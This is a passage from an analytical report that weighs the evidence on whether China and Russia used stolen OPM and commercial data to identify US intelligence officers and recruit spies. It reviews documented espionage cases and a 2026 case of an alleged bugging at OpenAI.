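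The CIA had no direct evidence of how China was doing this. Officials believed that Chinese analysts had combined stolen travel, health and personnel records, and one former official called it a "suave and professional utilization" of the data. Dorfman presented this as expert opinion about the most likely cause, and wrote that officials were "lacking a smoking gun".

He also described three other kinds of incident:

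- In 2012 Chinese and Russian operatives abroad approached the spouses of a few American officials whose sensitive jobs should have been hard to discover. In one case, Chinese operatives tried to harass and entrap an official's wife who was accompanying her children on a school trip to China. A former counterintelligence executive found it odd that such approaches began on the first day, at the airport. Usually a foreign service works out who is interesting only near the end of a visit.
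- Chinese intelligence tried more often to recruit Chinese American translators who worked for US intelligence agencies, when they visited family in China. Officials "wondered" whether the OPM theft was connected.
- Russian intelligence identified some of the CIA officers at the Moscow embassy, probably from differences between their pay and that of real diplomats. Officials thought China might have given Russia the OPM data that made this possible.

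The people who spoke to Dorfman under their own names were more cautious. Douglas Wise, a former deputy director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, said the intelligence agencies had assessed the damage from the OPM and other hacks. He said they had also changed how they screened applicants, because China could now study what the United States looked for and design a spy's life story to match. Duyane Norman, a former senior CIA official, said the theft was "confirmation of new threats we already knew existed". In the article, neither describes a particular use of an OPM file.

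### Incidents that came before the theft

The difficulty with blaming the OPM files is that several of these incidents happened before the known theft of the files.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 2010 | Chinese services are tracking flights and passenger lists, according to two former CIA officials |
| 2010–2012 | China destroys the CIA's network of agents inside the country |
| 2012 | Chinese and Russian operatives approach officials' spouses |
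| July 2012 | Earliest known trace of hackers in OPM's network |
| About 2013 | Chinese operatives follow CIA officers arriving in Africa and Europe |
| December 2013 | First trace of the activity that investigators later tied to the theft of OPM's files |
| July–August 2014 | Hackers copy the background investigation files |
| December 2014 | Hackers copy the personnel records |
| March 2015 | Hackers appear to copy the fingerprints |

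The other big thefts that Barr blamed on China also came too late to explain the events of 2012 and 2013. Hackers got into the Starwood hotel group in 2014 and Equifax in 2017, and Bennett and Hennigan dated the Anthem theft to January 2015. So the explanation has to involve a theft nobody has found, some other source of information, or a mistake by the officials.

### An earlier theft from OPM

A theft could have gone undetected because there are no network logs for most of the period in question. Foreign Policy quotes the former counterintelligence executive as saying US intelligence officials knew of the first OPM hack in 2012.

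But the same executive is the source for the approaches to spouses that year, so the evidence for both the early hack and the incidents it would explain depends partly on one person's memory. The House Oversight Committee based its date of July 2012 on malware that investigators found in 2015. If intelligence officials already knew in 2012, it is odd that OPM was not warned until March 2014. They might have learned of the hack by spying on the hackers and kept quiet to protect the source, though nobody has said so publicly.

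The hackers' behavior in 2014 also counts against this explanation. One intruder spent that spring stealing manuals for the systems that held the clearance files, and the other took nearly two months to reach the files and start copying them. A team that already had the files would hardly have needed the manuals or so much time. A different Chinese service may have taken the files first and not shared them, but there is no sign of that beyond the incidents themselves.

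### Passenger lists and airport records

In 2013, China could learn who was flying where from data it already had. By about 2010, its security services had databases of flights and passenger lists and used them for counterintelligence, according to two former CIA officials who spoke to Foreign Policy. Former officials also said that Chinese intelligence had hacked biometric data, such as face and fingerprint records, from Bangkok's international airport.

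Travel records explain the surveillance at airports better than the OPM files do. To have a team waiting at passport control, a service has to know which flight someone is on, and an SF-86 lists past trips but not upcoming flights. If Chinese counterintelligence already suspected an American diplomat who had served in Beijing, and later found the same name on a passenger list for Djibouti, it could send a team to the airport without the diplomat's clearance file.

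The OPM files are also hard to use for finding CIA officers, because they didn't include background investigations for CIA jobs. Checking an embassy's staff list for people missing from the files doesn't work for an officer who flies in for a few days and isn't on the list. Some officers would have had OPM files from earlier jobs, but for most of them the files would have been useful only alongside travel data, which might have been enough by itself.

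### What China learned from the CIA's agents

Another possible source is the disaster the CIA had just suffered in China. Former officials quoted in Dorfman's 2018 *Foreign Policy* article, *Botched CIA Communications System Helped Blow Cover of Chinese Agents*, said that Chinese authorities began tracking down the agency's informants across the country in late 2010 and killed about 30 people. The *New York Times* had earlier reported more than a dozen deaths.

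Five current and former officials blamed the losses on the system the CIA used to communicate with its sources. The agency had brought it from the Middle East, where governments watched the internet less closely. New sources got a temporary version, so that a double agent could expose only that version. But a technical error connected the temporary version to the main system, and FBI and National Security Agency testers confirmed that an expert could get from one to the other. Investigators also suspected careless fieldwork and an informant, later identified as the former CIA officer Jerry Chun Shing Lee. The officials thought Lee alone could not explain the losses, because he would not have known the names of most sources.

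None of this involved the OPM files, which the hackers copied about two years after the killings. But people often conflate the two stories or overstate the certainty of the later one. Eisenman (2020), in *China Reform Monitor No. 1448*, summarized Dorfman's investigation as showing that China had used the OPM files and other data to identify "dozens of U.S. spies". Dorfman used "dozens" for the people China had imprisoned or killed after breaking the communication system, and gave no such number for the officers followed in Africa and Europe. Gizmodo wrote that the OPM theft was one of the sources of China's data, but Dorfman had reported only that officials believed it was.

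The loss of the network may nevertheless explain some of what happened next. Once Chinese intelligence had identified a source, it could follow that person to meetings with a CIA officer. By 2013 it could have known the faces, and perhaps the names, of many officers who had worked in China. Lee had worked extensively in Beijing and would have known colleagues there even if he didn't know their sources. When those officers moved to Africa, a Chinese team could have recognized them. Dorfman's sources don't discuss this possibility in the article, but it fits the dates and would not have required stealing data on millions of people.

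### Could officials have misread the pattern?

Officials were puzzled in 2012 and 2013, but OPM didn't announce its breach until 2015, and Dorfman published his interviews in 2020. Learning about the theft may have led the officials to blame it for earlier events. They may also have remembered the wrong year. If some of the airport incidents happened in 2015, the OPM files are a much better explanation for them.

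The pattern may be less striking than it seemed, because CIA officers report being followed from the airport but have nothing to report when nobody follows them. To know whether China had become better at finding officers, we would need to know how many missions went unnoticed before and after, and Dorfman's sources gave no figures.

Passenger lists, combined with what China had learned from the captured network, seem the best explanation for the incidents around 2013. The approaches to spouses are harder to explain this way, since someone had to connect a traveler to a husband or wife with a secret job, which an SF-86 would allow. But those approaches also have the earliest date, and China could have found a spouse with the same surname through an officer it had already identified.

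The other two claims have no firm dates, so their timing doesn't rule out the OPM files as a source. OPM may well have held files on translators who worked on contract for American agencies. But translators also have to apply for a visa to visit family in China, so Chinese authorities could have learned about them from their applications or from their relatives.

In Moscow, the clue was supposedly pay, but OPM found no evidence that hackers had reached its payroll systems. The personnel records taken in December 2014 might still have shown unusual promotions or gaps. Russia also had its own sources. Bennett and Hennigan reported that Russian hackers spent several months in the State Department's unclassified email system in late 2014, where they could have learned a good deal about who did what at an embassy. China could plausibly have helped Russia too, since one former official told Dorfman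 in 2018 of "strong indications" that China had shared what it learned about the CIA's communication system.

### The loan fraud case

In June 2018 it briefly looked as if ordinary criminals had obtained some of the OPM data. Kariva Cross, a Maryland woman, pleaded guilty to taking part in a scheme to get personal and car loans in other people's names from the Langley Federal Credit Union in 2015 and 2016. In *Woman Pleads Guilty to Bank Fraud Conspiracy and ID Theft* (2018), the U.S. Department of Justice said the scheme used the stolen details of OPM breach victims.

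The use of the data for loan fraud was hard to reconcile with a Chinese intelligence operation. Senator Mark Warner wrote to the Justice Department to ask how American residents had got the data, as Axios' *How a loan scammer clouded the OPM breach's China link* (2018) recounts. Three days after its announcement, the department revised the headline and added a clarification. Many victims of the loan fraud had said they were also victims of the OPM breach, but investigators didn't yet know where the thieves had got the data.

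That is a much weaker claim, because "numerous" victims means little without the total. About one American adult in twelve was in the stolen clearance files, so a thief with the details of 100 random adults would have about eight OPM victims by chance. A list stolen from an employer or insurer with many federal workers would include far more. Prosecutors would have had good evidence that the data were used if they had found that every victim of the fraud was in the OPM files.

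Christopher Burgess, a former CIA officer, read the court papers for ClearanceJobs' *Is the OPM Data Breach Data Being Used for Identity Theft* (2018) and found nothing in them showing that the thieves had used OPM data. He suggested Anthem as another possible source, since it insured many federal employees. Axios's experts said criminals might have tricked people into giving up their details with fake messages about the OPM breach, a tactic US-CERT had warned about in 2015.

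Victims can also be wrong about the source of a fraud, and one lied about it. A Customs and Border Protection analyst ran up debts on travel and furniture, then swore that an identity thief was responsible and blamed the OPM breach. The analyst pleaded guilty to fraud and making a false statement (U.S. Department of Justice, 2019).

### Equifax, and what officials have said since

At the February 2020 press conference on the Equifax indictment, a reporter asked David Bowdich, the FBI's deputy director, whether there was evidence that anyone was already using the stolen data. "There is not at this time," he replied, according to Rev's *Transcript* (2020). He called the targeting of government officials a possibility that the FBI had "not yet seen" in this case. The press conference came two and a half years after the theft and was meant to show how serious the theft was, so he had good reason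 to mention an example if he could.

Burgess wrote in 2018 that Equifax data was for sale on criminal websites, but he gave no example. Brian Krebs had seen no large-scale sale of the data by February 2020.

In December 2020, officials made broader claims about China's use of stolen data in the third part of Dorfman's series, reprinted by The Business Standard. A serving senior intelligence official listed Equifax, Anthem and Marriott and said, "there's nothing they don't know about us". American agencies were trying to rebuild the combined database that they thought China had. They then compared it with intelligence about what China wanted, and warned the people China seemed likely to target. Preparing the OPM data alone "took us forever", the official said. This effort shows that the government took the threat seriously, but not that China had approached any of the people who were warned.

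Unnamed officials told Dorfman that private Chinese companies processed the OPM files for spy agencies. If they did, the data were used in a limited sense, even if no officer ever acted on the results. Evanina said on the record that Chinese companies "play a key role in processing this bulk data", but the article doesn't quote him naming the OPM files. Alibaba and Baidu, two of the companies named in the article, did not respond to requests for comment.

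Later remarks by former officials can also sound more conclusive than they are. David Shedd, a former senior intelligence official, told Foreign Policy that similar files on an adversary would be "a treasure trove of enormous value" to the United States. He is surely right about their value, but his remark is not evidence that the stolen data were used.

### Grading the claims

In the table, "documented" means court records or a published investigation support the claim. "Reported by unnamed officials" means officials said it happened but released no evidence. "Inferred" means someone concluded from other facts that the data were used. "Unsupported" means the sources above contain no evidence for the claim, or the evidence suggests a different explanation.

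| Claim | Grade | Main reason for the grade |
|---|---|---|
| Hackers copied OPM's clearance files in mid-2014 | Documented | A congressional investigation reconstructed the theft |
| The MSS combined the OPM files with Anthem and United records | Reported by unnamed officials | Clapper said days later that he had seen no evidence of use |
| Foreign services used some stolen data against US operatives | Reported by unnamed officials, and by Evanina on the record | The details are classified |
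| Cross-indexing compromised a network of engineers and scientists | Reported by unnamed officials | Two sources, who did not say what happened to the members |
| The CIA withdrew officers from Beijing | Reported by unnamed officials | Clapper denied it, and it would show a cost, not a use |
| Chinese operatives followed CIA officers from airports in Africa and Europe | Reported by unnamed officials | Three former officials described the pattern |
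| The OPM files made that surveillance possible | Inferred | It began before the known theft, and travel data explains it better |
| The OPM files led China to officials' spouses | Inferred | The approaches date from 2012 |
| The OPM files helped China find translators to recruit | Inferred | Officials only wondered about a link |
| Russia used OPM data from China to identify CIA officers in Moscow | Inferred | Russia had other possible sources |
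| Chinese companies processed the OPM files for spy agencies | Reported by unnamed officials | Evanina confirmed only the general practice |
| The OPM files exposed the CIA's agents in China | Unsupported | China caught them before the theft, and officials blame the communication system |
| Criminals used OPM data to obtain loans | Unsupported | Prosecutors said they did not know the source of the data |
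| Someone used the Equifax data against an American official | Unsupported | The FBI had seen no such case by February 2020 |

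## Do spy services need stolen files to recruit or blackmail people?

Chinese intelligence officers have recruited people in the United States without any public sign of using stolen files. In the best-documented cases, they found people through friends, LinkedIn, invitations to speak at universities and background reports that anyone in America can buy. Blackmail is rare in known American spy cases of every kind. But court records seldom explain how an officer first chose whom to approach, which is when a stolen file would help most.

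### What moved Americans who spied

A Defense Department research center keeps a database of Americans who spied. Herbig (2017), in *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015*, used it to study 209 people. The table shows their strongest motives, as a percentage of everyone who began spying in each period.

| Strongest motive | 1947–1979 (68 people) | 1980–1989 (74 people) | 1990–2015 (67 people) |
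|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 44% | 63% | 37% |
| Divided loyalties | 22% | 18% | 35% |
| Grievance, usually about work | 17% | 7% | 15% |
| Winning someone's favor | 7% | 9% | 10% |
| Coercion | 7% | 0% | 0% |

Money was the most common motive in every period, though loyalty to another country or cause was almost as common in the last one. The shares for money are mostly lower than those Burkett quoted from an older study, probably because that study counted only people with a single motive. Among such people, Herbig's figures for money in the first two periods are 45 and 76 percent, close to Burkett's.

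Coercion played some part for 11 of the 209 people Herbig studied. It was the main motive for five, all of whom began spying before 1980. Knake knew of only one American blackmail case, but Herbig's category also includes other kinds of pressure. Herbig attributes the decline in coercion to two changes. After the Berlin Wall fell, the Soviet bloc could no longer trap people's relatives and threaten them. Americans also became more accepting of homosexuality, so threats to expose it lost much of their force.

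A stolen file helps a recruiter mainly when the spy service approaches the person first, which is fairly unusual. Herbig had information on how 66 people since 1990 began spying. Of these, 39 volunteered, friends or relatives recruited 11, and foreign intelligence services recruited 16, about a quarter. In the most recent group, 44 percent held no current clearance when they began, although some had held one earlier.

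Even when money was the motive, a list of debts might not have identified the person. A psychiatrist cited by Herbig interviewed three spies who had wanted money and concluded that the underlying motive was usually a fear of failure. A ranking in *Psychology of Espionage*, a CIA study, puts loneliness among the top vulnerabilities, ahead of drug abuse and illicit sex. Crises over debt, work or depression rank third. The SF-86 has questions about debts and drugs, but not about loneliness.

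### Spies nobody caught

Herbig's data include only spies the authorities discovered, which probably skews the results toward volunteers and paid spies. Many volunteers visit or phone embassies that the FBI watches, so they are easier to catch than people a foreign officer quietly approaches abroad. Payments can also leave bank records. Someone who hands over one document under threat may never contact an embassy or receive money. The motives are also partly guesswork, because researchers inferred them from press reports, court papers and what spies said after their arrest.

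On the other hand, a spy who had acted under threat would have a strong reason to tell the court, in the hope of a lighter sentence. So coercion should be fairly easy to detect among spies who were caught.

With so few cases, chance matters too. If coercion were the main motive of about 4 percent of caught spies, a random sample of 67 would include no coerced spies about one time in twenty. If coerced spies were also half as likely to be caught, they could make up about 8 percent of all spies. So the data are good evidence that coercion is uncommon, but they don't show that it has disappeared.

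The larger problem is that the data stop in 2015, a year after hackers copied the OPM files, so they show how spying worked before the theft. Court cases since 2015 are better evidence of the theft's effects, but there are far fewer of them.

### Invitations to speak

Xu Yanjun joined the MSS in 2003 and became a deputy division director in its Jiangsu branch. From at least December 2013, he targeted employees of leading aviation companies. The Justice Department's *Chinese Government Intelligence Officer Sentenced to 20 Years in Prison* describes his method. Using aliases, front companies and universities, he invited engineers to China, often to give a talk, and paid their travel costs and a stipend. While MSS officers took a guest to dinner, Xu and others copied or hacked the computer left in the hotel room.

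In March 2017 an engineer at GE Aviation in Cincinnati received one of these invitations through LinkedIn. The engineer gave the talk two months later and met Xu. The FBI then took over the correspondence, posing as the engineer. By February 2018 Xu was asking for a list of the files on the engineer's work computer. That April Xu traveled to Belgium to meet the engineer, bringing cash and photographs of his supposed recruit. Police arrested him there, and a jury convicted him in 2021.

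To make this approach, Xu needed to know the engineer's employer and specialty, which engineers routinely list on LinkedIn. An FBI affidavit in *United States of America v. Ji Chaoqun* (McKay, 2018) appears to describe the same engineer and states that this person had no security clearance while at the company, so OPM may well have had no file on the engineer. The Equifax data could have supplied a home address, but not an employer or a specialty.

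### Background reports at $50 each

Xu also bought information about possible recruits through Ji Chaoqun, a Chinese engineering student in Chicago. The MSS had found Ji at a career fair in China in January 2013, according to the appeal ruling in *United States v. Ji Chaoqun* (St. Eve, 2024). In August 2015 Xu asked Ji for background reports on eight scientists and engineers, and named three companies to buy them from. Ji emailed the reports under the subject line "Midterm test questions". A few weeks later Xu asked for a report on a ninth person.

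The companies were Intelius, Instant Checkmate and Spokeo, which sell personal information to the public. Charges on Ji's cards came to $397 on the day he sent the first eight reports, or about $50 a person. Xu paid him $1,000. Intelius blocked visitors from China and Spokeo accepted only American cards, which explains why Xu needed someone in Chicago. Ji later told an undercover FBI agent that it was "inconvenient" for the officers to pay from China. McKay thought Xu was also testing whether Ji would be useful.

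All eight people were naturalized American citizens born in China or Taiwan. At least seven worked for, or had recently retired from, defense contractors approved for classified work. OPM may therefore have held files on some of them, although not everyone who works for such a contractor has a clearance.

Hackers had finished copying the OPM files a year before the purchases, and later accounts blame the Jiangsu branch more often than any other part of the MSS. If Xu could have looked these people up in the stolen files, he had less reason to pay for reports. He may have wanted their current addresses, or only to test Ji. Or he may have had no access to the files, because the MSS restricted them or because a different branch had stolen them. The purchases are modest evidence that the files were not circulating freely within the MSS by August 2015.

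McKay doesn't explain where Xu got the eight names. Someone could have picked them from the OPM files and passed on only the names, or Xu could have found them on company websites. The affidavit also doesn't describe an approach to any of the eight.

Commercial reports can be unreliable. Clym's *Court case on TruthFinder* summarizes a legal complaint that accuses the sellers of Instant Checkmate reports of claiming, without evidence, that their reports are the most accurate available. But an old address or a mistaken arrest record may not matter much to a spy service taking a first look at a possible recruit.

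Social Security numbers, the most sensitive data in the Equifax theft, are also sold illegally. *Feds Charge Alleged 'TLO' Underground Data Broker* (Dissent, 2024) covers the case of a Baltimore man accused of selling personal information on more than 5,000 people, including their Social Security numbers. Such services let criminals look up nearly anyone in America quickly and cheaply.

Ji also tried to get inside the government himself. He joined the Army Reserve in 2016 and falsely stated on his SF-86 that he had had no contact with a foreign government. He hoped to become a citizen, get a clearance and do cybersecurity work at the CIA, the FBI or NASA, and he expected the job to give him access to their databases, according to the Justice Department's *Chinese National Sentenced to Eight Years for Acting within the United States*.

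### Paid to write reports

Spy services were paying people to write harmless reports, then asking for more sensitive ones, long before LinkedIn. Herbig describes the case of James Fondren, a retired Air Force officer. In the late 1990s, he met Tai Shen Kuo, a Louisiana businessman who worked for a Chinese intelligence officer, at their country club. Fondren was trying to start a consulting business, and Kuo's Chinese contact became its only client, paying $800 to $1,500 a paper. Fondren later took a Pentagon job, regained his top secret clearance and put classified material into some of the papers.

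Kuo met another source, the Pentagon weapons analyst Gregg Bergersen, at a party in 2006. Bergersen wanted a lucrative consulting job after leaving government, and Kuo offered to make him a partner in a planned defense firm. Kuo told him the information was going to Taiwan. A background investigation file might have led Kuo to either man, but it wouldn't have recorded what Bergersen hoped to do in retirement.

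LinkedIn made it easier to find such people. ClearanceJobs' *Chinese Intel Addicted to LinkedIn* (2020) describes Dickson Yeo, who worked for Chinese intelligence and paid people working for the Army, the Air Force and the State Department $2,000 per report. It compares his case with that of Kevin Mallory, a former CIA officer whom a Chinese recruiter contacted on LinkedIn.

Mallory seems at first to be the kind of person a stolen file would expose, because in early 2017 he owed $230,000 and was months behind on his mortgage, as Dilanian (2019) reported in *How a $230,000 debt and a LinkedIn message led an ex-CIA officer*. The LinkedIn message came that February from a recruiter for a Shanghai think tank, according to NDTV's *Kevin Mallory was convicted of conspiring to sell secrets*. Mallory flew to Shanghai in March and April and met a man who called himself Michael Yang. He concluded that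 Yang was an intelligence officer but kept dealing with him. In May he wrote to Yang, "Your object is to gain information, and my object is to be paid", as quoted in Hong Kong Free Press' *Ex-CIA agent Kevin Mallory receives 20-year jail sentence for spying for China* (2019).

The dates make it unlikely that stolen files revealed Mallory's financial trouble. An OPM file copied in 2014 could not have shown that he was behind on his mortgage in 2017, and the Equifax theft began in May 2017, three months after the LinkedIn message. Mallory's clearance had ended in October 2012, according to the Justice Department's *Former CIA Officer Sentenced to Prison for Espionage*, and he then ran his own consulting business. The recruiter may have known only that he was a former official who might want work. Mallory's debts were probably a major reason he accepted, whether or not the recruiter knew about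 them.

Chinese state-owned companies use a similar cover to obtain trade secrets. ITIF's *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats* (2025) reports that they have hired people from American industry through local consulting firms or branches of Chinese companies. Academic work can also serve as cover. An indictment alleges that Rogers, a former Federal Reserve adviser, gave Chinese intelligence officers information in return for gifts and travel (The Washington Times, 2025). One of the officers told him before a 2014 visit not to worry about the cost.

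### "Open to work"

The government dismissals of 2025 gave recruiters another group to approach. *Open to Work for America's Enemies*, Liman and Beck's 2026 survey of spy cases, reports American intelligence warnings that Russia and China had told their services to target disgruntled federal workers, including people with "open to work" banners on LinkedIn. A profile with that banner shows a recruiter where someone worked and, unlike a clearance form from 2014, that they may need money now.

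The warnings describe what foreign services wanted to do. Liman and Beck don't name anyone who lost a government job and then became a spy through such an approach, and many of the people in their survey were still employed when they began spying. ClearanceJobs' *Espionage in 2025 Wasn't Cold War Theater* (2026) also lists cultivating clearance holders on LinkedIn and direct MSS approaches to Navy personnel among China's methods in 2025.

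Jinchao Wei, one of the sailors in Liman and Beck's survey, began talking on social media in February 2022 with someone who claimed to be a naval enthusiast working for a Chinese shipbuilder. Wei told a friend in the Navy that he suspected espionage, and the friend advised him to cut off contact. Wei instead moved the conversation to an encrypted app and sold thousands of pages of Navy documents. He and another sailor, Wenheng Zhao, received less than $30,000 in total. At that price, a spy service can afford to approach many people who turn it down.

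The OPM files might still help a spy service decide whom to message. In August 2015 Evanina said he was most concerned about people without solid counterintelligence training, according to emptywheel's *The Questions the NCSC Doesn't Want to Answer* (2015). CIA officers abroad faced greater risk but knew what to look for. The files cover many contractors and civil servants who might take a flattering offer of consulting work at face value.

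### Blackmail over secrets

None of the court records described above mentions a threat to reveal information from an SF-86. That fits Knake's argument that applicants remove much of the potential for blackmail by telling the government their secrets.

A recruiter can also create leverage without knowing any old secrets. ClearanceJobs notes that the government employees who sold reports to Yeo would find it hard to explain the work to their employers. Someone who has taken $2,000 from a stranger for a report has something new to hide, even if the report contained nothing classified. Handing over a secret document makes the problem much worse. Threatening to expose this new secret is probably more effective than threatening to expose an old affair or drug habit, because the employer doesn't already know about it. But the account of Yeo's case doesn't say that he threatened anyone.

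A spy service can also blackmail someone with a false accusation. In Estonia, recruiters coerced an officer with a fabricated rape allegation, according to Breached.company, a secondary source. Being honest on a clearance form does not protect anyone from an accusation made up later.

A recruiter can also use romance to get secrets without making threats. Liman and Beck describe David Slater, a retired Army officer working as a civilian at US Strategic Command, who sent classified information to impress someone he had met on a dating site. The person claimed to be a woman in Ukraine and called him "my secret informant love". A recruiter could do this without knowing what Slater had written on any government form.

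### Pressure on relatives

A government can coerce a person with nothing to hide by threatening their parents or other relatives. To do this, it needs to know who the relatives are, where they live and whether the person is close to them. It also has to be able to harm them, which usually means they live in its territory.

The Chinese government already holds much of this information about people born in China. Its household registration records cover families, and it can question relatives. It may not know which emigrants now have valuable jobs, but LinkedIn or a $50 background report could often supply that. The SF-86 would add more about Americans whose connections don't appear in Chinese records, such as an applicant with a close friend in Shanghai. It could also confirm which relatives an emigrant still talks to.

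The 2012 detention of a Taiwanese intelligence official's wife in Shanghai is good evidence that China has tried this, though the attempt failed because her husband refused to come. Chinese officials have also allegedly coerced people living in America. In *Eight Individuals Charged as Illegal* (2020), prosecutors accused eight people of conspiring to act as Chinese agents in a campaign of surveillance, harassment and stalking. But the campaign aimed to make residents return to China, not to make them spy.

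There is less evidence from espionage cases. The Washington Times (2025) reported on a warning that listed coercion of students and faculty among the ways foreign actors obtain American research, and said that China's government often victimizes Chinese Americans. The approaches to officials' spouses that Dorfman reported were different because they targeted family members who were traveling. McKay writes that Chinese intelligence typically focuses on recruiting ethnic Chinese, mainly because of shared language and culture, but does not mention threats to anyone's family.

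Herbig's data suggest that known spies rarely acted under this kind of pressure. Of the 67 people who began spying since 1990, at least 31 had relatives abroad, but coercion of any kind was a motive for only two of the 67. Many of those relatives probably lived in countries that had no wish to threaten them, but having family abroad is still a poor predictor of coercion.

The data are also most likely to miss pressure on relatives. A person whose mother is still in Nanjing may stay silent for years, even after refusing to cooperate, while someone who has confessed to an affair can report a blackmailer fairly safely. Herbig gives the fall of the Berlin Wall as a reason for the decline, but it ended the Soviet bloc's hold over relatives, not China's. The small number of known cases is therefore weaker evidence about pressure on relatives than about blackmail over secrets.

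### What bulk theft adds

Buying reports works well once a service has a list of names. At the prices Ji paid, reports on the 2,170 people in the hypothetical shortlist above would cost about $108,000, while reports on all 21.5 million people in the OPM files would cost more than $1 billion. A service that has the stolen files can search everyone in them by past posting or foreign contact, without knowing in advance whom it wants.

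LinkedIn offers a similar search for people who advertise their careers. It is probably more useful than the OPM files for finding an aviation engineer at a private company, because it is current and includes people who never applied for a clearance. The OPM files are hardest to replace as a source of private details that brokers rarely sell and of information on people who conceal where they worked. They could expose an intelligence officer who would never answer a headhunter. The Equifax data add much less for recruitment, because a service could buy similar details about the few people it wanted to approach.

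Stolen files are also safer to use than purchased records. The FBI traced Ji's purchases through his card statements, his email account and his internet address in Chicago. If Xu had looked up the same eight people in a stolen database in Nanjing, no American company would have had a record of it. No stolen files appear in these cases, which shows that recruiters can do without them but is weak evidence that nobody used them to choose whom to approach.

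## Who has targeted AI lab staff so far?

The people accused in 2025 and 2026 of targeting AI companies and AI experts have real or alleged ties to Saudi Arabia, Russia and China. No public evidence shows that any of them used OPM or Equifax data. The most detailed public case concerns an OpenAI employee, who had much easier ways to learn about his colleagues than using stolen records.

### The recorder at OpenAI

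On September 30, 2026, an OpenAI security team found an audio recorder in an executive conference room in San Francisco. Someone had wrapped it in toilet paper and plugged it into the back of a television. On October 9 the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi national who had been an engineer at OpenAI since July 2025, and the company fired him. The US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) lists the charge as using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations.

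The room had no camera when the recorder was placed there around September 28, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). Other cameras had shown Alfozan near the room about six times that month, although he had no authority to use it. OpenAI then added a camera, which filmed him looking behind the television on October 5. At about the same time, he allegedly left a bag containing his wallet, identification and a second recorder in another room. KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026) says the October 5 footage shows him planting the device, but by the FBI's account, OpenAI had found it five days earlier.

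The personal information in this case was where executives would be. Alfozan allegedly used a workplace tool to ask about meeting rooms, calendars and the locations of leadership meetings (Forlini, 2026, *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting secret recording device*). The FBI says he also used his wife's account to ask a chatbot how to build and install a recorder and encrypt the audio.

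OpenAI said it had no indication that Alfozan had improperly accessed or taken source code, customer data or model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. But executives' conversations can be valuable too. Prosecutors say they found hundreds of audio files on his personal computer, including dozens recorded at OpenAI throughout September, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026). If so, the recording began well before anyone installed the device OpenAI found. Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026) adds that at least one recorded meeting included representatives of a foreign government, and that investigators found AI-generated transcripts sorted by date and content.

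Alfozan pleaded not guilty on November 6. His trial is due to start on January 20, 2027, and he faces up to five years in prison, according to *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial* (Constantin, 2026).

### Did Saudi Arabia direct it?

Prosecutors have described Alfozan's Saudi contacts at length, mostly to argue that he might flee. They have not accused Saudi Arabia, or any other state, of directing him.

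They say a member of the Saudi royal family repeatedly tried to recruit him to an AI venture in Saudi Arabia. He replied that he would not leave OpenAI until his stock vested, according to ABC News' *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room planned to fly* (2026). In May 2026 the royal told him that Saudi Arabia needed him more than the United States did, and he answered "100", apparently in agreement. He was also a venture partner in a Saudi investment firm.

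As described, this was an attempt to hire him. Prosecutors have not alleged that anyone persuaded him to stay at OpenAI and spy. An engineer who expects to join a new venture might also want to take information along without being asked. Prosecutors left the motive open in October, writing that his conduct was criminal whether he meant to enrich himself, help a foreign government "or both", as quoted in Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026).

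The family's travel is also in dispute. Alfozan had booked one-way tickets to Saudi Arabia for October 12. Prosecutors say that after his arrest, the Saudi government paid for his wife and son to leave sooner, and that when that flight fell through, a member of the Saudi military booked them another. His lawyer said the service member is the wife's brother-in-law and that she left because of a visa problem, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), in *OpenAI会议室窃听案*. The defense also said the family had planned to spend his paternity leave in Saudi Arabia, and that he had a US citizenship interview scheduled for November.

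His lawyers pointed out that he had bought the October tickets more than two weeks before he allegedly installed the recorder. That argument would be stronger if the recordings had started on September 28. If they cover all of September, he may already have been recording when he bought the tickets.

The Saudi government also offered to help pay his bail. The offer shows it cared what happened to him, but governments sometimes help citizens in trouble abroad who weren't acting on their behalf.

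On November 24, Alex Tse, the magistrate judge who had first ordered Alfozan held, allowed his release on a $1 million bond. Tse said the court was dealing with "no spy story" at that point, as reported in Deccan Chronicle's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026). He was ruling only on whether to keep Alfozan in jail. The defense had told the court that prosecutors admitted finding no new evidence that Alfozan was stealing trade secrets or acting as a Saudi agent. Prosecutors replied that their investigation was not finished, and the next day they asked the court to revoke his release.

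The equipment doesn't settle the question either. OpenAI called the recorder sophisticated and said it could evade detection. But Forlini noted that the device in the FBI's photograph is branded Seeed Studio, a company that sells electronics online. A spy service would normally give an agent better technical help than a chatbot, though it might also prefer parts that nobody could trace to it.

The published evidence that Alfozan went looking for the recorder is fairly strong, because a camera filmed him doing it, but the evidence that he was working for a government is weak so far. Officials nevertheless described the case as a foreign threat from the first day. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, spoke of protecting American intellectual property "from foreign threats" in the statement announcing the arrest.

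### Trade secret cases

In January 2026, a San Francisco jury had already convicted another AI engineer, Linwei Ding, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. While working at Google and involved with technology companies in China, Ding had copied confidential documents about the chips and software in Google's AI data centers. A conviction for economic espionage doesn't require proof that a foreign government asked for the theft.

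In a dispute between two American competitors, Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued OpenAI over confidential information that former xAI employees had allegedly brought with them. A federal judge in California dismissed the suit in June 2026 and did not let xAI amend its complaint again. Law360's *Judge Tosses xAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI* reported that the judge found xAI had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used the information. The ruling was about OpenAI's conduct, so it doesn't establish whether any employee took confidential information.

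An employee who copies files already has the access a foreign recruiter would look for. Stolen personnel records could help a spy service find such an employee, but they play no role when the employee acts alone.

### Following Palantir's employees

Palantir is a software and defense company, not an AI lab, but the case involving its employees is the clearest recent example of a foreign government allegedly sending someone to target a technology company's staff in person.

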